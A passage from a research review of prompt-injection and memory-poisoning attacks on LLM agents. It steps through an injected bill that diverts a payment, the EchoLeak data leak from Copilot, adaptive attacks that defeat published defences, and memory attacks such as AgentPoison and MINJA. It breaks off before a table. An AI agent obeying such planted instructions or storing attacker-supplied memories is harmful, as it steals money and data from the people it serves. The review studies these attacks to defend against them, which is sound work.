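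Some cases fall between these definitions. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who hide instructions in text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chatbot. The user enters the attack, as in direct injection, but is also its victim. An attacker can also use a jailbreak as the content of an indirect injection. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, ended the session when Greshake and colleagues typed in jailbreak prompts, but it followed the same kind of prompt when the text came from a web page.

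*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, offers a rule for counting cases. Malicious instructions in an email and in a web page count as the same attack if both exploit the missing boundary between instructions and data. A downloaded file that does its damage by running as ordinary software counts as a different attack, even if it arrived in the same email.

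### One injection, step by step

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a banking task in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored as a text file. One attacker goal in the same environment is to make the agent send as much money as possible to another account. Combining the two gives the following sequence.

1. The model asks to read the file, and the program runs the file tool. So far the agent is doing its job.
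2. The program adds the contents of the bill to the context window. The bill contains a message addressed to the model about another payment, which supposedly has to come first.
3. The model takes this message as an instruction. Its next output is a request to run the transfer tool with the attacker's account number.
4. The program carries out the transfer. The task requires the transfer tool, so a check that looks only at the tool's name finds nothing wrong.
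5. The money leaves the account. The model then pays the real bill and reports to the user that it has done so.

The user may notice nothing until the bank statement arrives. The defender can intervene at each step. A filter can inspect the bill before the model reads it, training can make the model less likely to obey the message, and a stricter check can examine where the account number came from. The operator can also lock in the agent's plan before the agent opens the file.

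### A formal definition

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define the attack as the replacement of one task by another. The user's task, called the target task, consists of an instruction $s^t$ and data $x^t$. The application joins them and sends the result to a model $f$, so without an attack the user receives

$$f(s^t \oplus x^t)$$

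where $\oplus$ means joining two pieces of text. The attacker has an injected task with its own instruction $s^e$ and data $x^e$. The attacker can't change $s^t$, but can replace the original data with a compromised version:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

The application then computes $f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x})$. The attack succeeds if the model performs the injected task instead of the target task.

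Liu and colleagues illustrate prompt injection with a hiring manager who uses a model to screen résumés. The target instruction asks whether an applicant has at least three years' experience with a particular programming library, and the target data is the résumé. An applicant adds an instruction to answer yes, perhaps in white letters on a white background. The manager can't see the added text, but it is preserved when the PDF is converted and reaches the model.

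The function $\mathcal{A}$ describes how the attacker combines the pieces. The simplest method appends the injected task to the data. Others insert special characters that suggest a break, tell the model to ignore what came before, or add a fake answer so that the target task appears finished. Liu and colleagues combined these methods into one attack and tested it alongside the individual methods on ten models and seven tasks. The combined attack was consistently effective and outperformed the individual methods.

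They also tested ten defences and found none sufficient. The five meant to prevent injection either had limited effect or made the model noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks. The best of the five meant to detect compromised data worked well in some cases but missed a large fraction of that data in others.

The definition excludes false data that comes without an instruction. If a fraudster sends an invoice that only lists the wrong bank account, and the agent pays it, that is ordinary invoice fraud. The definition also fits agents less well than it fits résumé screening, because in the banking example the agent performs the attacker's task as well as the user's, not instead of it. An attacker who wants to avoid notice would probably prefer this.

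### From demonstrations to measurement

Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in February 2023. They built a mock assistant on GPT-4 that could search, open web pages, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. They also tested Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in Microsoft's browser. They hid the injected instructions in comments in local copies of pages to avoid exposing other people.

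In one session, the hidden instructions told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. After answering a question about the weather, the chatbot asked about the user's plans and work. The tester said he was a journalist and later shared a name. Bing Chat then offered him a link to an online community, with the name encoded in the address. If he had followed it, the attacker would have received the name.

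Other demonstrations produced biased summaries, an email that made the assistant forward it to the user's contacts, and an instruction that persisted in stored notes. Attacks on GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger programs. Greshake and colleagues reported these results qualitatively, so they showed that the attack was possible against a product people were using, but gave no success rates.

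AgentDojo made it possible to count. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments, for office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking, with 74 tools between them. They wrote 97 tasks for users and 27 goals for attackers, then paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

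After each of the 629 cases, a program checks the state of the environment, for example whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. The set has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which notes that AgentDojo also tests whether an agent can achieve the attacker's goal when a user asks for it openly. Without that baseline, a low attack success rate might only mean that the task was too hard.

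Task difficulty had a large effect on the results in 2024. The agents solved fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models tried to follow the injected instructions but failed to complete them. One attack required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, although the agent often completed one of the two steps.

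The best version of the attack achieved the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o. The introduction to *AgentDojo* gives a figure below 25% for the best-performing agents, which clearly doesn't describe these experiments. In the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of the text that the tools returned, they succeeded 92% of the time. Injections worked better near the end of a tool's response, with average success rates of up to 70%. Correctly naming the user and the model raised the success rate by only 1.9 percentage points, but a wrong guess about either roughly halved it.

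### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, which OWASP names as its example of goal hijack, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailboxes, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the flaw's history as told by Aim Labs, the research group that found it.

The attack began with an email to an employee. Copilot would read the email only if it resembled something the employee asked about, so the researchers wrote a long message with sections on many office subjects and repeated their instructions in each. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts failed to flag the email because it was addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI.

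Later, the employee asked Copilot a question on one of those subjects, and Copilot put the email into the context window next to internal documents. The hidden instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in that window and include it in the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed another way of writing them. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the address, including the sensitive information, over the network.

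The last obstacle was that the browser would load images only from an approved list of sites. The researchers found a Microsoft Teams service on the list that would fetch an outside address on request, and they sent the data through it. They also wrote in the email that its "recipient" should never mention it, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and public disclosure followed on June 11. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, rates its severity as critical, with a score of 9.3. EchoLeak is good evidence that an outsider could have stolen data from a widely used product, although Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

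Ravia calls EchoLeak the first attack of its kind that needed no action by the victim. The underlying method was older. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had already seen a dozen products leak data through links, usually after a user clicked. He attributes such leaks to a combination of private data, text from an attacker and a way to send information out.

The attack depended not only on the injection but also on an incomplete link filter and an overly broad list of approved sites, which are ordinary weaknesses in web software. If Microsoft had fixed these weaknesses, the email would still have misled the model, but the data would have stayed inside the company. Aim Labs drew a different lesson and developed a product that inspects AI systems while they run. It has a commercial reason to prefer that remedy, but its account of the flaw is detailed, and Microsoft's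 fix supports that account.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

A defence can look excellent if its designers test it with old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team chose an attack method to suit each defence, and the method adapted after failed attempts.

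Most of their automated attacks followed the same loop. A program proposed hostile texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the scores to write better texts. In one version, a language model suggested changes to the most promising texts. In another, the team trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

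Ten of the 12 defences target prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Attacker's goal | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text with delimiters according to its source | Unauthorised action by an agent | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Unauthorised action by an agent | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep prompt and data apart | A fixed phrase in the output | Every case tested |
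| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injected instructions | Unauthorised action by an agent | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers look for injections | Unauthorised action by an agent | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier looks for injections | Unauthorised action by an agent | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests the data with a secret key | A different classification task | Over 80% accuracy on that task |
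| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request | Unauthorised action by an agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The other two defences, which target jailbreaks, also failed at least 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues caution against ranking the defences by these numbers, since the tests differed. In a subset of scenarios where the team compared human attackers with the automated search, the search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

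The conditions in these tests favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power. The search attack on the detectors also received each detector's confidence score after every attempt. A fraudster who emails a company once gets no such feedback, but several of the detectors are publicly available, so a fraudster could practise on a private copy first. The participants in the competition also succeeded with limited information about the systems they attacked.

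The figures also come from older models, including GPT-4o in AgentDojo and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the adaptive tests, so they can't be applied directly to models released in 2026. Newer models may be better trained against injection, but they are also more capable of finishing an attacker's task once they accept it. The gap between the results of fixed and adaptive tests does carry over to newer models. An attack success rate of 1% or 2% on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works unless testers have also designed attacks to break it.

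Adaptive evaluation of defences remains uncommon, and Baek and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of the studies they reviewed. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 claims in their sources that a particular safeguard applies to a particular attack. Only 278 of those claims (42%) came with a direct assessment, and few of these assessments found strong protection.

### Prompts and detectors

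The simplest defence is to add words to the prompt. The program can put delimiters around the text that tools return and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them (Spotlighting), or repeat the user's request after each tool result (Prompt Sandwiching). In AgentDojo, several defences improved performance on ordinary tasks, presumably because they drew more attention to the original instructions. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

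The adaptive attacks got around both defences by presenting the malicious action as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Emphasising the user's task doesn't help when the malicious action appears to be part of it. The attacks' success also casts doubt on Reddy and Gujral's proposed remedy for EchoLeak, which is to tag outside emails and tell the model never to follow commands within the tags. That might have stopped the original email, but Spotlighting uses the same idea, and it failed more than 95% of the time when attackers could adjust their text.

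A detector is a separate model that classifies text as safe or suspicious. Operators can place it in front of almost any system without changing the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues report that a detector reduced the attacker's success rate in AgentDojo to 8%, but it also flagged so much harmless text that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Nasr and colleagues tested a detector from the same supplier, Protect AI, and raised the attacker's success rate above 90%. The attack texts that succeeded often looked like routine company policy, so a detector strict enough to reject them would also have rejected much real policy.

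*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) found less dramatic results in a smaller experiment, which used 16 AgentDojo cases and an agent built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Adapting the attack to a detector raised its success rate from zero to 31.25%. With a warning in the prompt instead, the adapted attack succeeded in 43.75% of cases, compared with 56.25% without any defence. These defences may therefore still have stopped some adapted attacks, although the difference between the detector and no defence is only four attacks. The attack was weaker on AgentDojo than on a benchmark with shorter texts, perhaps because, as the paper suggests, AgentDojo's long contexts made the hostile text harder to optimise.

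Nasr and colleagues broke two defences that use information the attacker isn't supposed to have. One of them, Data Sentinel, gives a model the suspicious text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it. The successful attacks redefined the terms of the user's task without openly replacing it.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call presumably came from the tool results and not from the user. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that takes effect only when the agent isn't summarising. Even without that knowledge, the search for attack texts happened to find some that triggered the malicious call only in the first run.

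Other designs inspect the action instead of the text. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a guard model placed just before tool execution, and measures both the attacker's success and the number of user tasks the agent still completes. The tests include AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which the agent has to follow some helpful third-party instructions. AgentDyn is useful because a defence that rejects every instruction in outside text would score well on security while making the agent useless for such tasks.

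Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as part of a defence because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But combining several detectors didn't stop the adaptive attacks, which got past all of them. Whether detectors do any better against memory attacks is a separate question.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model to treat text differently depending on its source. StruQ uses two levels, the prompt and the data. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks more roles, like those in Codex, with tool output at the bottom. When levels conflict, the model should follow the higher one. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy* tries to reinforce this ranking in the model's intermediate representations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and answering.

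Training a model to rank instructions by their source addresses the cause of prompt injection more directly than a filter does, but the ranking is still a learned behaviour. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, allowed 2% of the attacks in the fixed version of AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate to 96% with a search-based attack. Their attacks on trained models often imitated system-level instructions, which led the models to give the lowest-ranked text the highest priority.

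In earlier research on image classifiers, training on a fixed collection of manipulated images gave little protection against new ones. Classifiers became more robust only when their developers generated fresh attacks throughout training, and even then mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. The same approach may help language models, but searching possible sentences for attacks is much harder than searching small changes to an image.

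Even a perfect ranking would leave some cases open. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a document, those instructions have the user's authority, at least for that task. The model must still decide which of them the user would want it to follow. The user would probably want it to follow a supplier's payment terms and would not want it to follow a request to email the company's supplier list, but both appear in the same document with the same source label.

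### Limiting what the agent can do

An agent without a payment tool can't make a payment, whatever it reads. Restricting permissions is therefore a more dependable defence than persuasion or detection, provided that the agent can still do its job without the missing tools.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple defence called a tool filter. Before the model sees any outside text, it chooses the tools the user's task requires, and the program disables the rest. If the user asks for a summary of recent emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading email and loses the one for sending it. The attacker's success rate against GPT-4o fell to 7.5%. The filter worked well because many of AgentDojo's user tasks only required reading information, while most of the attacks had to change something.

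In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The banking example is one of these, since paying the real bill and paying the attacker both require a transfer. The filter also fails when the agent has to see the result of one step before it can choose the tools for the next. In a long session, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until a later task makes the right tool available. AgentDojo didn't test this at the time.

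Nasr and colleagues did not attack the tool filter. Better wording would probably help an adaptive attacker less against this defence, because no wording can restore a disabled tool. The attacker would have to choose a goal that the remaining tools could achieve, or influence which tools are selected by getting text into the user's original request.

Willison's three conditions suggest a coarser rule of not giving one agent private data, outside text and a way to send information out together. Removing any of the three would have prevented EchoLeak, but useful office assistants tend to need them all. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added an option to restrict Copilot's use of external communications, and they accept that Copilot will sometimes ignore relevant information under such restrictions.

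Broad permissions are also poor at separating good uses of a tool from bad ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent in a sandbox that allows email. An injected instruction can make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message, and the sandbox would not block it. To stop this, the program has to track which data is in the message and where it came from.

### How CaMeL tracks data

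CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") is a 2025 design that builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. Its first author, Edoardo Debenedetti, also led the work on AgentDojo. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how the parts fit together.

The first model, the planner, sees the user's request but none of the outside text. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second model, the quarantined reader, processes documents and returns values such as an amount or a date. A separate program, the interpreter, executes the plan, runs the tools and stores the values. Nothing the reader produces goes back to the planner as an instruction.

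Suppose an employee asks such a system to pay the latest invoice from a supplier. The planner writes a plan with three steps: find the email, have the reader extract the amount and account number, and call the payment tool with those values. The email contains an injected request to send the payroll file to an outside address. The request may well change the reader's output, but the plan has no step for sending files, so the system doesn't send the payroll file.

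Separating the models doesn't protect the values themselves. The injection could instead persuade the reader to return the fraudster's account number, or the fraudster could simply write that number on the invoice. The plan would then call the right tool with the wrong argument. CaMeL deals with this by attaching labels, called capabilities, to every value. They record the value's sources and who may read it. In the invoice example, the labels might look like this:

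| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount due | Supplier's email | Finance staff and the supplier |
| Account number on the invoice | Supplier's email | Finance staff and the supplier |
| Account number on file | Company's supplier register | Finance staff and the supplier |
| Payroll file | Company's own records | Finance staff |

Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, its arguments and their labels to a policy, which allows or denies the call. The company could write a policy that accepts account numbers only from the supplier register. This policy would deny the payment to the fraudster because of the number's source, however convincing the email was. A second policy could compare the recipient of an outgoing message with the list of permitted readers, and so keep the payroll file inside the company.

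The policy applies the same rule to crude and sophisticated injections without having to recognise either as an attack, which is its main advantage over detectors and training. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the design works without access to the model's internals, so a company can use it with a model it rents from someone else.

The policies still have to be right. An invoice is the normal source of an amount due, so the company's policy would presumably accept the amount in the supplier's email. A fraudster who changed that amount would succeed unless another rule compared it with the purchase order. *AgentDojo* notes a related weakness of isolated designs. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation and text on one hotel's page leads the reader to recommend it, the attack succeeds without an unauthorised tool call.

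A policy controls only the actions it checks. In EchoLeak, data left the company when the browser displayed Copilot's answer. A designer who applied CaMeL to Copilot would have to treat displaying an answer as a tool call, with a rule about outside images. Otherwise, the same leak could occur even with a correct policy.

The system loses usefulness mainly because it plans before reading. It handles "pay this invoice" well, since the steps are predictable, but would struggle with "do whatever the client asks for in this email", because the plan depends on an email that the planner has no access to. Strict policies also delay legitimate transactions. When a supplier changes banks, someone has to update the register before the payment can go through, although many finance departments would want that check anyway.

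CaMeL wasn't among the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so those results aren't evidence for or against it. An attacker who adapted to CaMeL would look for a permissive policy or a mistake in the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies the choice of Python as one source of such mistakes, because Python lets programs change a value's type, jump to another step after an error and inspect their own code. These features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. *CaMeLoT* responds by adding temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

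The system also has to keep the labels for as long as it keeps the data. Suppose the interpreter writes the account number from the email into the company's notes file but doesn't save the label that names its source. When the system reads the number a month later, it will treat it as part of the company's own records, and a policy that classes those records as trusted will allow the payment.

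## Memory poisoning: how a stored entry changes later behaviour

A poisoned memory only has to enter the store once, whereas an injected instruction has to be in the context window every time it takes effect. After that, the agent's own program copies the stored entry into the window, where it looks like something the agent already knew. Truong-Le and colleagues classify an attack as memory poisoning only if it couldn't work without the stored entry. A stored false note that misdirects next month's payment would qualify, but an email that misleads the invoice reader today would not.

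### What the attacker needs

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, define a memory system as three parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, W, R)$$

$S$ is the store, $W$ is the function that writes to it, and $R$ is the retrieval function from Du's equations. In the invoice system, $S$ is the notes file, $W$ is whatever makes the reader save a note, and $R$ is whatever brings that note to the payer.

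Memory poisoning works only if the agent writes something to memory, the attacker controls what it writes, and a later session retrieves the entry and acts on it. Each of these can fail separately. For example, an agent might process a fraudster's invoice without saving anything. It might save the date of the invoice but not the bank account. Or the false account number might stay in memory unused because the company never buys from that supplier again.

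Du's equations update memory at every step. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning through tool results, the program writes to memory only when a session ends and retrieves entries before the next one begins. If the company runs one session a month, a false tool result in May can't affect the agent through memory until June. If the agent relies on the false entry in June, the record of that session may repeat it and lead to a second false entry.

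An agent can retrieve an entry without acting on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures retrieval and use separately. Retrieval succeeds if the false memory appears among the results for a later query, and use succeeds if the memory changes the agent's answer, plan or choice of tool. The stored memory doesn't have to match the hostile text, because the program may summarise or rewrite what it saves. Searching the memory for the text's exact wording could therefore miss the entry.

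### How content gets into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, the routes by which content reaches long-term memory. The channels differ in what starts the write and what determines the content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | Example in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | The instruction itself | The reader obeys a line in an invoice and saves a new account number |
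| Standing policy | Content that seems to fit a rule in the system prompt | The model's judgement | The reader has a general rule to save useful supplier details, so it saves the number without any instruction |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary | The number survives when the program condenses the month's work |
| Experience to procedure | A completed task that looks reusable | The model's judgement | An agent saves a routine for late invoices that includes a step the fraudster suggested |

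The agent stores information when it is explicitly told to. Users need this feature because they may want an assistant to remember an allergy or a deadline, but an outsider can exploit it through indirect prompt injection.

In the other three channels, the model infers what is worth keeping, so an attacker doesn't have to tell it to save anything. OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent with public code, has a standing policy to save relevant or important information. That policy would be reasonable for a careful human assistant, but it doesn't specify whether a stranger's claim about bank details qualifies. Compaction has a similar weakness if the summary prompt doesn't include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. An attacker can also influence when compaction happens by making a document long enough to fill the context window.

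The fourth channel writes to procedural memory. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, turns completed tasks into stored routines called skills and revises them after use. It treats steps that ran without an error as validated. A step that downloads a file from an attacker's site may never produce an error, so the agent can build later versions of the skill on it.

Dash and colleagues trace these openings to nine weaknesses. Two are limits of the model, which confuses instructions with data and loses track of who supplied what. Two are in the prompts, which have vague rules about what to save and allow compaction that ignores sources. The other five are in the surrounding program, which typically writes an entry to memory without checking it once the model has decided to save it. A better model could still store a plausible falsehood if nothing in the program checks where the claim came from.

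### Six attack classes

In explicit command insertion, an attacker places text in a web page, document or email that tells the agent to remember something. In conditional command insertion, the hidden text tells the agent to wait and save an entry once the user gives some ordinary reply, such as agreeing to hear more. The agent then appears to have the user's permission.

Salience-driven compaction poisoning depends on repetition. The attacker makes the same claim several times, perhaps in different words and in different parts of a document. When the model summarises the session, it treats the repetition as a sign of importance and keeps the claim in the summary.

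In policy-conformant fact injection, an attacker presents a falsehood as ordinary useful information. A guide to an office network might name the attacker's website as the normal place to re-enter a password. The agent saves this because its policy is to save useful facts. Liu and colleagues' formal definition of prompt injection would exclude the attack, because the guide contains no injected instruction.

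In false precedent insertion, an attacker stores a record that describes a task as though the agent had already completed it. The record copies the usual format of the agent's experience records and includes a harmful step in an otherwise sensible account. The agent later repeats the procedure because it seems to have worked before. In skill-procedure insertion, the attacker puts the harmful step in a stored skill instead, so it can affect every later task that the skill covers.

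Strong-signal and weak-signal attacks differ in what a defender could notice in the original text. A strong-signal attack contains a recognisable pattern, such as an order to save something. A weak-signal attack reads like legitimate content, and a defender can recognise it only by knowing that the claim is false or that its source should not be making it. Dash and colleagues class the two command attacks and compaction poisoning as strong, and the other three as weak. Compaction poisoning fits this scheme least well, because some of their templates blend the repeated claim into the document.

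### Measuring writes and later effects

MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, has 3,240 attack cases in six classes. Five of the classes have 600 cases each, and the sixth, skill-procedure insertion, has 240. A language model wrote the cases from templates that fixed the type of attack, the setting and the attacker's goal.

In each case, a user gives the agent a task that involves hostile material. After the session, a second language model, the judge, checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase. The agent then gets a question on a related subject in a new session, and the judge checks whether its behaviour reflects the false entry. Dash and colleagues compared a sample of the judge's decisions with human annotations and report that the two agreed.

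MPBench's attack success rate measures only the share of attempts that wrote an entry to memory. Dash and colleagues use "retrieval success" for the share of written entries that affected the later session, so it combines retrieval and use. The "whole attack" columns multiply the two rates to give the share of all attempts that both wrote an entry and affected the later session. All figures in this table are percentages.

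| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later effect, if written | OpenClaw: whole attack | HERMES: written | HERMES: later effect, if written | HERMES: whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25 | 44.23 | 8.1 | 42.67 | 86.33 | 36.8 |
| Conditional command | 67.89 | 13.79 | 9.4 | 76.00 | 92.76 | 70.5 |
| Compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 5.1 | 85.17 | 69.86 | 59.5 |
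| Plausible false fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 0.5 | 64.50 | 42.12 | 27.2 |
| False precedent | 31.67 | 11.72 | 3.7 | 73.33 | 35.45 | 26.0 |
| Skill procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33 | 61.67 | 36.0 |
| Average | 34.25 | 17.40 | 5.3 | 66.67 | 64.70 | 42.7 |

The most successful combination was a conditional command on HERMES:

$$0.76 \times 0.9276 \approx 0.70$$

About 70% of these attempts planted an entry that changed a later session. The least successful was a plausible false fact on OpenClaw:

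$$0.0833 \times 0.0593 \approx 0.005$$

About one attempt in 200 produced a false entry that had a later effect. The share of false entries that had a later effect is uncertain because it is based on so few entries. If Dash and colleagues ran all 600 cases on OpenClaw, about 50 produced a false entry, and only about three of those had a later effect.

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap between them comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves information more freely. It also starts compaction at 2,200 characters, the length of a few paragraphs, so a single hostile document can easily trigger a summary.

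The agents also reload memories differently. HERMES inserts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false entry is always in the context window. Developers also put their own instructions in the system prompt, so a false entry there may influence the agent more than the web page it came from. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to run a search tool.

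Commands that are stored more often can be less likely to affect later behaviour once stored. OpenClaw stored conditional commands far more often than explicit ones, but the explicit ones, once stored, had a later effect more than three times as often. Dash and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the user's reply made it seem acceptable to save the entry but didn't make the agent any more likely to search for it later. A benchmark that measured only the write stage would have ranked conditional commands as by far the greater danger on OpenClaw, although the two types have nearly equal success rates over the whole attack.

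These results may not hold for other models, and the test conditions were artificial. For email, Slack and web browsing, Dash and colleagues placed the hostile material beside the user's request and labelled it as untrusted outside data. A real agent would usually fetch the material with a tool and might see no such label. On the other hand, every follow-up question concerned the subject of the poisoned entry, which made retrieval more likely than in an average session.

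### An attacker who can write to the store

Success rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the studies give the attacker different access. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can add a few entries to the agent's memory or reference collection. The attacker also needs the user's request to contain a trigger, a short string of words chosen in advance. Each planted entry pairs a request containing the trigger with a harmful action. When the trigger appears in a user's request, the program retrieves these entries as examples, and the model imitates them. Other requests work almost as usual, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the attack.

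The attacker has to make the program prefer a few planted entries to thousands of genuine ones. Since the program compares embeddings, Chen and colleagues search for a trigger $x_t$ that moves every request containing it into one isolated region of the embedding space:

$$\min_{x_t} \; \mathcal{L}_{uni}(x_t) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{cpt}(x_t)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{tar}(x_t) \leq \eta_{tar}, \quad \mathcal{L}_{coh}(x_t) \leq \eta_{coh}$$

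The term $\mathcal{L}_{uni}$ falls as requests with the trigger move away from ordinary requests, and $\mathcal{L}_{cpt}$ falls as they move closer to one another. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The constraints, with limits $\eta_{tar}$ and $\eta_{coh}$, require the trigger to make the harmful action likely and to read naturally. The search uses the internals of an embedding model, but triggers found with one model often worked on others.

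Chen and colleagues tested three agents, for driving, answering questions and managing health records. They planted 20 entries among 23,000 driving experiences, four among 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, and two among 700 health records. In 81.2% of tests, every entry the program retrieved was a planted one. The attack reached its intended outcome in 62.6%, while accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than 1% on average. (The abstract of *AgentPoison* claims an attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate but not the end-to-end rate.)

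Even 62.6% may overstate the effect of the planted entries. In one version of the health-records test, the agent produced the harmful action in only 7.7% of cases after successful retrieval, yet the reported final outcome rate is 68.9%. The outcome measure apparently includes failures with other causes.

To carry out this attack, a fraudster would need to edit the company's notes and get an employee to use the trigger, which limits who could do it. Chen and colleagues argue that the first condition is realistic when an agent relies on an outside retrieval service or a source that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

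### An attacker who is an ordinary user

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that needs neither of those privileges. It uses only queries that any user could send, but it assumes that all users share one memory bank. The agent stores past queries there along with its reasoning, and looks up similar ones as examples for new queries.

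Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the records of patient B. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B. The agent repeats this link in its reasoning and stores the exchange.
2. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The earlier exchanges now serve as examples, so the agent keeps making the link.
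3. Eventually the attacker asks a question with no explanation at all, and the agent still goes to patient B. The stored query now looks ordinary.
4. Another user asks about patient A. The program retrieves the attacker's exchanges because the questions are similar, and the agent follows the same reasoning.

The gradual shortening matters because retrieval favours entries whose queries resemble the current one. An entry with a long, odd explanation attached would be a poorer match for a normal question.

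Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on agents for health records, web shopping and multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each experiment, they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries put the attacker's intended false reasoning into memory. That reasoning then appeared in 76.8% of the responses to victims' queries. The rate ranged from 57.0% for swapping patients to 98.9% for redirecting purchases with GPT-4o. These response rates do not measure harm to patients or customers.

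The shopping agent stored only tasks that the user judged successful. This helps keep mistakes out of memory, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can approve a poisoned result.

When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% in one patient-swapping setting but stayed above 80% in the two other settings they checked. A large hospital would have far more than 100 harmless queries, so the results don't show how well a dozen malicious ones would work there. Keeping a separate memory for each user would block the attack as described unless the attacker took over someone's account.

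### An attacker who supplies a document

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only something the agent will read, such as a web page or shared file, and can neither edit the memory nor talk to the agent. The fraudulent supplier in the invoice example is in this position. Pulipaka and colleagues call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false entry has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

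They wanted one template that would work with many documents and many false memories. To find it, they used the same kind of search loop as Nasr and colleagues, in which one language model proposed templates and another explained why they failed. To make the false memories easier to retrieve, they used another search to reword each one to resemble questions a user might ask later, while a judge rejected versions that changed the meaning.

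The main test combined documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 false memories, 500 about a user's preferences, beliefs or personality and 200 about actions, such as how the agent should use its tools. The first two columns of percentages below show how often each model saved the false memory when it controlled its own memory tool. The last column shows how often a model acted on a false memory about actions when that memory was in its context window during a related task.

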